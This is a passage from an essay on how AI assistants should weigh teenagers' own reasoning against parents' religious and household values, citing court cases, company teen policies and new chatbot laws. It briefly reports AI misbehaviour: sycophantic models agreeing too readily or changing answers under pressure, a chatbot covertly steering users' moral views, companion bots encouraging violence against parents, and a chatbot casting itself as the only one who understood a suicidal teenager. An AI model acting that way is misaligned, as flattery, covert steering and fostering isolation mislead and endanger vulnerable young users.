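Under the principle of evolving capacities, parental direction should give way as a child becomes able to decide. The British case *Gillick* shows how a court might apply it. Victoria Gillick challenged official advice that doctors could give contraception to girls under 16 without their parents' consent, and the House of Lords ruled against her in 1985. Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide yields once the child has "sufficient understanding and intelligence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways to read such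 a standard. Either the child's view starts to count at a threshold, or it gains weight gradually. The gradual reading suits religious doubt better, because a teenager may understand what confirmation means long before she is ready to settle what she believes. On either reading, an unwise choice doesn't prove that she was incapable of choosing.

American courts have given great weight to parents' religious claims. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court sided with Amish parents who had refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade, although the state required attendance until 16. It did so partly because high school would expose the teenagers to worldly values at a formative age and so endanger the community's way of life. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because only one of the three teenagers had testified that she shared her parents' objection to high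 school, and he wanted the courts to hear the other two. The majority replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, not the children. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, uses the case to show what happens to a 15-year-old who is denied a say in her education.

*Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) concerned much younger children. A Maryland school district added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to primary-school lessons, then stopped letting parents take their children out of those lessons. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court ordered the district to warn religious parents and let them withdraw their children from the lessons while the lawsuit continued. Justice Samuel Alito relied on *Yoder* and stressed that the books presented contested views as correct to impressionable children, with a teacher's authority behind them. Justice Sonia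 Sotomayor dissented, arguing that merely exposing children to ideas their parents reject doesn't burden a family's religion.

Neither case gives the girl's parents a claim against OpenAI or Google, because the First Amendment restrains governments and nobody makes her open the app. The justices' disagreement still helps describe what assistants do. An assistant exposes her to an idea when it tells her that many believers have doubts, but it comes closer to what worried Alito if it tells her that doubt is braver than faith. A 15-year-old can resist such a message better than a 6-year-old, though.

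### When influence on unsettled values is wrong

Sharma and colleagues' definition of value judgment distortion is hard to apply to a 14-year-old whose values are still unsettled. But that doesn't entitle other people to shape her values however they like in the meantime. The arguments about upbringing suggest three other questions: whether an influence bypasses her reason, whether it narrows her later choices, and whether the adult she becomes would endorse it.

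The easiest test to apply to a teenager is whether an influence bypasses her reason, because this doesn't depend on what she already values. Millum contrasts hypnotising someone without his consent, so that he no longer wants whisky, with explaining to him that heavy drinking raises the risk of cancer. Both change what he wants, but only hypnosis bypasses his judgment. The philosopher Michael Hand similarly regards indoctrination as persuasion by non-rational means. In a passage quoted in *Autonomy, Rationality and Religious Initiation*, he writes that it leaves people with beliefs "resistant to revision and correction".

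Applied strictly, the test rules out too much, since parents use habit and example to teach a toddler to share long before she can follow an argument. It can also miss objectionable influence that does work through reason. An assistant might give the girl only sound arguments, but all on one side and faster than she could answer them. The chatbot in Teng and colleagues' experiment asked sensible questions while hiding which way it was leading. Hohl's conditions for parents would help, because they require truthfulness and respect for other views as well as reasons.

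Asking whether an influence narrows later choices can reveal harm done by good arguments. Suppose an assistant convinces a 16-year-old boy, with reasons he understands, to tell his parents he never wants to see them again. The assistant hasn't bypassed his reason, but he may be unable to repair the damage. The test also counts against an assistant that gives so many verdicts that a teenager never learns to reach her own. But most changes in values would pass it. If an assistant flattered the girl for two years until she thought prayer was for stupid people, the change would pass because she could still go back to church.

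The remaining test is what the teenager would approve of as an adult. John Rawls thought guardians should choose as the child would if she were old enough to decide rationally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this may give no answer, using the example of a boy who could either play football or go to his violin lesson. He may become a professional footballer who is glad his parents let him play, or a violinist who is just as glad they made him practise. Similarly, a woman might approve of her assistant's influence if it had made her secular, or of her church's influence if it had kept her devout.

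An adult's disapproval of her upbringing is more informative than her approval, because she disapproves despite its influence on her. The philosopher of education Paul Hirst came to think that his parents had wronged him in his religious upbringing. According to *The Aims of Upbringing, Reasonable Affect, and Parental Rights*, he complained that nobody had tried to show him that questioning the family's doctrines was legitimate and important. He objected to how his parents had taught him, which again raises the test of whether an influence bypasses reason.

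For a teenager, how an assistant influences her therefore seems to matter most. It should give her honest reasons, including those on the other side, and leave her free to disagree. It should take extra care when a step would narrow her choices and be hard to reverse. Considering the adult she will become is most useful for judging the assistant's methods. At 30, she would probably mind learning that it had flattered her or concealed its aim. All three tests could miss a slight push repeated over hundreds of honest conversations, and Hohl's concern about one dominant influence is a better guide in that case. The push matters less if she also hears from her grandmother, her friends and a teacher who disagrees with all of them.

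### An aunt, a teacher, a library and an assistant

Even honest influence can be inappropriate if it comes from the wrong source. The girl's aunt may tell her that she stopped believing at 20 and never regretted it. The aunt loves her niece and has lived by what she says, and the girl's parents can tell the aunt if they think she has gone too far. Many liberals would object if a teacher at a state school used a lesson to urge the same view, because pupils have to attend and the teacher has public authority. The teacher could still explain why some people believe and others doubt. A library has books by both, and the girl can choose among them.

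She opens an assistant by choice and can find many views there, as in a library, but it also composes an answer for her, which makes it more like the aunt. Swift's reason for letting parents share their convictions doesn't apply to it, though. A daughter needs to know what her parents believe in order to know them, but she can get good help from an assistant without knowing what it would say if asked for its own view of God. An assistant can seem as knowledgeable as a teacher, but it isn't accountable to a school that her parents can complain to.

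An assistant's best justification for getting involved is probably that the girl asked it to. She has a mind and a conscience of her own, and is entitled to ask for help in using them. Her request justifies helping with the question she brought, but not promoting an outlook she didn't ask for.

It is less clear how the assistant should respond if she asks what it thinks. A friend would tell her, and a refusal might seem evasive. But Hohl thinks parents shouldn't monopolise influence on one child's values, and the same reasoning applies more strongly to a company that could influence the values of a generation. It applies much less to moral questions on which reasonable people agree. If a boy asks whether it was wrong to mock a disabled classmate, an assistant can say yes, as any decent adult would.

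Any deference the girl owes her grandmother comes from years of care that the assistant did not receive. The family's wishes still matter to the assistant because the girl loves her family and has to live with them, and because her parents have some authority over her. That authority shrinks as she grows up, so her parents' wish that an assistant not discuss religion with her should count for more at 12 than at 17. At any age, it should count for very little if she needs help because her parents are hurting her.

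## Commitments for an assistant that teenagers confide in

When the girl who doubted her prayers asks an assistant whether doubt is wrong, her parents aren't there to say what they want, and nobody can judge how mature she is. So the company has to decide beforehand how its assistant should weigh her family's claims against her own. Existing rules give little help, because companies and legislators wrote them mainly to prevent suicide, sexual content and emotional dependence.

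### What companies' rules cover

OpenAI bases its principles for users aged 13 to 17 on four commitments: to put safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, to encourage offline relationships, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to set clear expectations. ChatGPT should also take extra care with "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior". That rule would cover a girl who wants to hide a starvation diet from her mother, but presumably not one who wants to keep her religious doubts to herself.

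OpenAI's announcements of these principles and of ChatGPT for Teens don't mention religion, or what the assistant should do when a teenager disagrees with her parents' values. The closest they come is a statement by the head of the American Psychological Association, who wants trusted adults to supervise young people's use of AI and young people to develop "independent thinking". Some parents who supervise closely won't welcome independent thinking about the family's faith.

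Anthropic limits Claude to adults, and Roth reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic will start predicting when users are underage* that the company is developing a way to identify and remove users under 18. Anthropic says its constitution for Claude calls for guidance that is honest and preserves the user's autonomy. That principle is harder to apply to a 14-year-old who gets past the age check than to an adult, because her parents still have some authority over her.

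Character.AI promises under-18s a version of its model that is less likely to produce "sensitive or suggestive content", according to a copy of its terms kept by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks such documents. That clause doesn't cover whose values a character expresses. Google turned on Gemini in its classroom software for schools in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), so some pupils may get an assistant from their school before their parents have decided whether they want one at home. That month, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those involving chatbots (TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026)).

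### Laws and official guidance

American states had enacted 16 chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026) by JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature. Many resemble California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 (Governor of California, 2025). It requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, tell minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them every three hours to take a break. JCOTS warns that the exemptions in such laws may be wide enough to cover mainstream chatbots.

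California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. The law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher (2026), *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Its sponsors also wanted companies to counter sycophancy and isolation (Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026)).

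New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, regulates conversation itself. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), it prohibits a dozen features when a companion chatbot talks with someone under 18. The law firm Fox Rothschild lists among these flattery, claims to a relationship with the user, and outputs "framed as the AI's personal opinions or emotional appeals". The firm says the law covers AI companions that give ongoing, adaptive responses, which could include ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted in both news reports, thinks the wording doesn't make clear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

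The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* prohibits a chatbot from encouraging minors "to maintain secrecy" about their conversations, to isolate themselves, or to avoid seeking help from "licensed professionals or appropriate adults". The word "appropriate" matters because for some teenagers a parent is the wrong adult to tell.

These provisions govern how a chatbot relates to a child, but not what it may tell her about God, marriage or obedience. American legislators would find it hard to regulate that too, because JCOTS reports that people still disagree about whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech and whether users have a right to receive it.

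International guidance is broader. UNRIC's *UNICEF: Guidance on AI and children* lists requirements such as safety, privacy, fairness and transparency, which UNICEF draws from the Convention on the Rights of the Child. A developer would still have to work out how the Convention's articles on conscience, parental guidance and culture apply together to a girl who isn't sure she wants to be confirmed. UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* notes that few jurisdictions have adopted rules specifically for chatbots, and urges governments to prevent harm instead of reacting to it.

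### What parents can set and see

Parents who link their account to a teenager's ChatGPT account can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off voice conversations and manage what it remembers, but they can't read the conversations, according to TechRepublic. The teenager has to accept the link, and the parent is notified if the teenager later removes it (Neowin's *OpenAI launches parental controls for ChatGPT to protect teens*). OpenAI also notifies parents when there are signs of possible self-harm and when it closes a linked account over violent threats. In August 2026, it added notifications about eating disorders and said it limits what these messages reveal.

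This is a reasonable compromise between the girl's privacy and her parents' need to know about danger, but it depends on families using it. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, point out that parental controls on social media haven't helped most families, because parents don't understand them or don't turn them on. Both work with Common Sense Media, which found gaps in OpenAI's earlier controls. JCOTS recommends starting every minor's account on the strictest settings, with no memory between conversations, and letting parents loosen them. That would protect children whose parents never open the settings page. But without memory, an assistant talking to a boy who is furious with his mother on Thursday couldn't recall that she sat up with him all night on Monday.

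### Three policies for contested values

Suppose a 15-year-old's parents forbid her to date until she is 18, and she asks an assistant whether the rule is fair. A company could train the assistant to reply in one of three ways.

| Policy | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Follow the parents' values | Explains why her parents want her to wait, and encourages her to keep the rule |
| Stay neutral | Sets out the reasons families give for and against such rules, and stops there |
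| Support her own reasoning | Asks what she thinks the rule is for and what she would want instead, then helps her test her answer |

An assistant that follows parents' values would need a description of those values, perhaps a paragraph that the parents write in the settings. The best argument for following parents' values is that parents, unlike the company, know their child, are responsible for the child and will live with the results. If every family wrote its own paragraph, one company's model would also be less likely to push millions of teenagers toward the same values.

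But a teenager often confides in an assistant because it isn't her parents. If it argues their case without telling her, it deceives her, and if it does so openly, she may take her questions to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Axios that teenagers denied a safe product would do this. Parents also disagree with each other, and a father could use his paragraph to say that his son's attraction to boys is an illness. Parents would do better to use such a setting to supply facts. For example, an assistant told that a family keeps the Jewish Sabbath won't suggest a Saturday job as the obvious answer to a boy's money troubles.

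There is a strong case for neutrality. Nobody appointed OpenAI or Google to teach teenagers about religion, and a neutral assistant treats devout and atheist parents alike. But choosing which views to present still requires judgment. It is accurate to say that some families allow dating at 15 and others wait, but this presents the parents' rule as one option among several, when they may believe it is a duty. Neutrality is also wrong where reasonable people agree, for example that it is cruel to share a classmate's private photograph. On contested questions, even a fair list of positions may not help a teenager decide what to do.

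Supporting a teenager's own reasoning fits best with what psychologists know about internalisation, since teenagers hold values more firmly when they have their own reasons for them. It also prepares them for decisions they will make without an assistant. The experts Neugnot-Cerioli consulted saw teenagers' wellbeing largely as a set of capacities, including judgment and the ability to tolerate discomfort, and teenagers develop these by using them. But this policy can put independence above all other values. Self-direction lies opposite tradition on Schwartz's circle, so an assistant that keeps asking "but what do *you* want?" favours self-direction. A 13-year-old may also be less able to reason through such a question than a 17-year-old, and a teenager in danger needs help before any discussion.

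The last policy still seems the best default, as long as her reasoning includes what she owes other people as well as what she wants. The assistant should stay neutral about the conclusion when reasonable people disagree, treat what it knows of the family's beliefs as information, and speak plainly about cruelty and danger. Eight commitments could turn this policy into behaviour that a developer can train and test. The evidence for them is indirect, and much of it comes from adults.

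### Speaking about absent parents and their beliefs

An assistant should not judge a parent after hearing only the teenager's account. Anthropic says that Claude shouldn't give "excessively confident verdicts" when it has only one side, and gives the example of agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. Yet Claude often agreed too readily in conversations about relationships. Models' verdicts on a quarrel can also depend on how the user tells the story, and a verdict on a teenager's mother would be no more reliable.

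A child whose parents hurt her may need somebody to tell her it is wrong, and an assistant can do so by judging what they are said to have done without judging them as people. If a girl writes that her father locks her out at night, the assistant can say that no parent should do that and ask whether she has somewhere safe to sleep. It also helps if the assistant uses the rest of the conversation. Anthropic describes a user who asked whether their texts were clingy. Claude Opus 4.7 said they weren't, but pointed out the anxious thoughts the user had mentioned during the conversation. An earlier model had changed its answer under pressure.

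The assistant should also describe the family's tradition as its thoughtful members would. The girl who doubts her prayers may think that her church expects believers to feel God's presence. Many believers would tell her that prayer can feel empty for months, and that they keep praying because they regard faith as more a promise than a feeling. She can reject that view, but only once she has heard it. Teenagers often misperceive what their parents want them to value, and this commitment addresses that error. No experiment found so far has tested whether a fairer description of a tradition helps teenagers think about it.

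Critics could reasonably ask who decides which members are thoughtful. A model might choose the most liberal theologian it can find and present a faith that the girl's grandmother wouldn't recognise. To guard against this, the assistant should include the demanding parts of a tradition and say where its members disagree. Developers could ask people from that community, including conservative ones, whether the description fits them. The assistant could also suggest a question for the girl to ask her grandmother, such as "Have you ever found it hard to pray?"

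### Questions first, and opinions with their rivals

On contested values, the assistant should ask before it advises, because the same message can mean different things. A boy who writes "my parents want me to study medicine" may want permission to refuse, help in choosing a course, or a way to tell them he has already failed chemistry. It takes one line to ask which he means. Asking what he thinks his parents are worried about also brings in their side, which a sycophantic model tends to leave out.

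Questions can annoy someone who wanted an answer, and they can also steer what that person thinks. The chatbot that changed moral ratings in Hong Kong did so largely by asking questions. The assistant should therefore ask only one or two, be ready to explain why it is asking, and answer factual questions at once. It should also ask hard questions about both sides. If it asks a doubter why her parents need her to believe, it should be just as ready to ask what she would miss if she left.

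When a teenager asks the assistant for its view on a contested matter, it should give one only alongside the best rival views. She may learn less from "I can't have opinions" than from seeing how the assistant weighs a difficult question. But the runaway trolley experiment weakens the case for this commitment, because people followed ChatGPT's verdict about as often whether or not it came with reasons. Rival views might make teenagers less likely to follow the assistant's verdict, but they might also make it seem better considered.

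New York's law is a further obstacle, because an answer that begins "I think you should be confirmed" looks very much like the kind of personal opinion it prohibits. The assistant could instead assess the arguments, for example by saying that going through with a public promise she doesn't mean is a serious thing to ask of anyone, and that a believer might answer that many people make the promise first and grow into it. It is uncertain whether New York would accept even this. On contested values, assessing the arguments without giving a verdict is probably the better practice everywhere. Where decent people agree, the assistant can speak plainly without presenting its answer as a personal opinion.

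### Other people, and warmth without loyalty

OpenAI's principles already commit ChatGPT to pointing teenagers towards people they trust. This is worthwhile even when nothing is wrong, because most of what parents know about their children's lives is what the children choose to tell them. Among adults who asked Claude for personal guidance, 22 per cent mentioned other support they had sought, from family and friends to professionals and websites. The rest may have had such support without mentioning it, but an assistant can't assume so.

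A teenager may take "have you considered talking to a trusted adult?" as a polite way of ending the conversation. The assistant would be more useful if it asked who in her life has been through something similar and helped her work out what to say first. For the girl, that might be "Gran, did you ever stop believing for a while?" No trial has shown that such prompts lead teenagers to confide more in people, so developers should measure whether they do. The assistant should also ask whether the person is safe to tell, instead of assuming that family always is.

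The assistant should not claim to have feelings or loyalty. With teenagers, OpenAI already rules out romantic language and implied feelings, and Axios reports that it also rules out terms of endearment. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Fortune that the company had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model. A British survey cited by Neugnot-Cerioli shows why this is needed. In it, 35 per cent of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with an AI chatbot felt like talking to a friend. The figure was 50 per cent among children with special educational needs or a health condition that required professional help.

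Loyalty deserves as much attention as feelings, because it affects how a teenager sees other people. When a teenager is quarrelling with her mother, "I'm on your side" sounds kind but implies that her mother is on the opposing side. The office of Buffy Wicks, one of the Californian legislators behind SB 1119, describes an extreme case in which a chatbot presented itself to Adam Raine as the only one who could understand his pain.

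An assistant can be warm without making false claims about itself. "That sounds like a hard evening" is kind and doesn't imply that the assistant suffered through it too. Warmth matters because teenagers may prefer a warm chatbot, as most children did in the conversational-style experiment, and a cold one could send them to a companion app. But avoiding false claims may not be enough. Torney and Radesky observe that teenagers can still set ChatGPT to be more "warm" and "enthusiastic", and that this tone may affect them emotionally regardless of how the model describes itself.

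### House rules and privacy

An assistant should defer to parents on household rules, even when their reasons aren't very good, but not on safety or conscience. It won't help a 14-year-old get round a ten o'clock phone ban, although his parents may be wrong about blue light, but it can help him argue for half past ten. Parents have to run a household, and teenagers mostly accept parents' authority over customs and safety.

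The main difficulty is that families disagree about which rules involve conscience, as the girl and her father may over church. It helps to separate attending on Sunday morning with her family, which takes her time, from being confirmed, which requires her to declare a belief. The assistant can give the father's wishes considerable weight on attendance, though less at 17 than at 13, and very little on what she declares.

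The assistant should also tell teenagers in advance what their parents can see. Under OpenAI's current controls, it could show a teenager a short message before her first personal conversation, explaining that her parents can't read the conversation, that they may get an alert if she seems to be in danger, and that the company keeps a record. OpenAI argues that "public clarity about model behavior matters for both fairness and safety", and what parents can see is among the details that matter most to a teenager.

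Telling teenagers about the alerts has a serious drawback, because some will then avoid mentioning suicidal thoughts, and an alert might have saved one of them. But a girl who learns about the alerts only when her mother receives one may never confide in an assistant again, and will probably warn her friends. School counsellors face the same problem, and commonly explain the limits of confidentiality at the start. Researchers could compare different wordings of the message to see which deters the fewest teenagers from confiding.

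### Doubt and dating

The commitments mostly don't conflict when the assistant responds to the girl's doubt about her religion. The assistant asks whether she wants to understand her doubt, decide about confirmation or prepare to talk to her family. It describes how believers in her church understand doubt, and mentions that some people who leave stay close to their families while others lose those ties. It doesn't tell her she is brave for doubting. If she asks whether she should be confirmed, it weighs the arguments and points out that she could ask the priest for more time, which would keep both choices open. Then it helps her with the question for her grandmother.

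A ban on dating is harder, because the assistant has to disappoint somebody. Suppose a 16-year-old boy's parents don't allow dating before he finishes school, and he asks for a convincing excuse for coming home late on Friday, when he is really meeting a girl. The assistant should decline, because it would be helping him deceive his parents to break their rule. It can still take his wish seriously. It might ask what his parents fear, explain what families like his often hope to protect, and help him propose something they could accept, such as inviting her to dinner with his cousins.

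He may reply that this is hopeless and that he is going anyway. The assistant can't stop him, and a lecture would probably end the conversation. It should still answer questions about his safety, such as how to get home if the evening goes wrong. The balance also depends on what would happen if his parents found out. If they would be angry and take his phone, the rule still deserves weight. If they would beat him, or throw him out of the house for meeting a boy, secrecy protects him and the assistant shouldn't press him to tell them.

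### A "controlling" parent and a feared marriage

When a teenager calls a parent controlling, the word could describe a sensible phone ban or a frightening home. The assistant should avoid calling the parent controlling until it knows what happened. *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025) mentions reports of companion bots going much further and encouraging violence against parents.

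A company might want to train a detector to find the dangerous cases and alert somebody automatically. Suppose that 10,000 teenagers call a parent controlling, and 300 of them are in danger. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others would flag 270 teenagers correctly and 485 incorrectly. These figures are invented, but whenever danger is fairly rare, even a good detector can raise more false alarms than true ones. If the detector had learned to associate danger with strict religious or immigrant households, those families would face most of the false alarms. A flag should therefore usually lead the assistant to ask a question, such as "are you ever afraid of what will happen when you get home?", because an unnecessary question does little harm compared with what a mistaken report to the authorities can do.

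The assistant should give much firmer advice when a teenager fears a forced marriage. A 16-year-old writes that her parents have booked a summer trip to visit relatives abroad, that she overheard her mother discussing a wedding, and that her cousin came back from a similar trip married. She asks whether it would be selfish to refuse. The assistant should tell her plainly that nobody has the right to make her marry, and that refusing isn't selfish. It can explain that in an arranged marriage both people are free to say no, and that many people who defend arranged marriage reject forced marriage for that reason. This describes her tradition honestly, and may matter to her if she thinks she has to choose between her safety and her family's honour.

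It should then help her reach someone outside the family before she travels, because help is much harder to get abroad. In Britain, for example, forcing someone to marry is a crime, and a government unit advises people at risk. The usual suggestion to talk to a parent could be dangerous here, and an aunt or family friend might pass on what she says. Yet some models made that suggestion when answering children's questions about harm at home.

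### Where the commitments conflict

In the marriage case, the laws also work against each other's purpose. A sensible adviser would tell this girl to keep the conversation from her parents. Read literally, New York's clause on secrecy could forbid an assistant from telling her so, because the clause makes no exception for danger at home. A court might well infer an exception, since the same clause protects her access to "appropriate adults", but a cautious company may train its assistant to avoid the subject. If the girl also wrote that she would rather die than marry, California's rule on self-harm could trigger an alert to the people she is afraid of. Parents who control when she can use ChatGPT could also cut her off on the evening she needs it. Legislators could solve part of this by letting companies alert a child-protection service or another named adult when a parent appears to be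 the danger.

Outside emergencies, the commitment to point teenagers towards trusted people often conflicts with their privacy. The girl's grandmother would probably like to know about her doubts, and might help, but the girl should decide whether to tell her. The assistant can suggest once or twice that they talk, and should drop it if she declines. But it should keep suggesting that the boy who is being blackmailed with a photograph tell someone he trusts, because delay helps the blackmailer.

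Honesty about a tradition can also conflict with respect for conscience. If the girl's church teaches that leaving it endangers her soul, an accurate description includes that teaching, which may frighten her. The assistant shouldn't leave it out, since she has probably heard it and needs to think about it. It can describe the teaching as what her church believes, explain how other Christians understand the same passages, and ask how the idea affects her.

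A rough order of priority settles many of these conflicts. Physical safety comes first, followed by honesty with the teenager, her conscience and the family's household rules. The assistant's own wish to be agreeable should count for nothing. The order is least helpful when the assistant can't tell how serious a danger is. A 13-year-old who mentions that her father "sometimes slaps" her, and then asks for help with fractions, may live in a family where this happened once, or may be testing whether anybody will ask. Pursuing the remark may make her stop talking, but ignoring it may lead her to conclude that slapping is normal. The assistant should probably help with the fractions and then ask about her father, but no rule can determine how many times it should ask.
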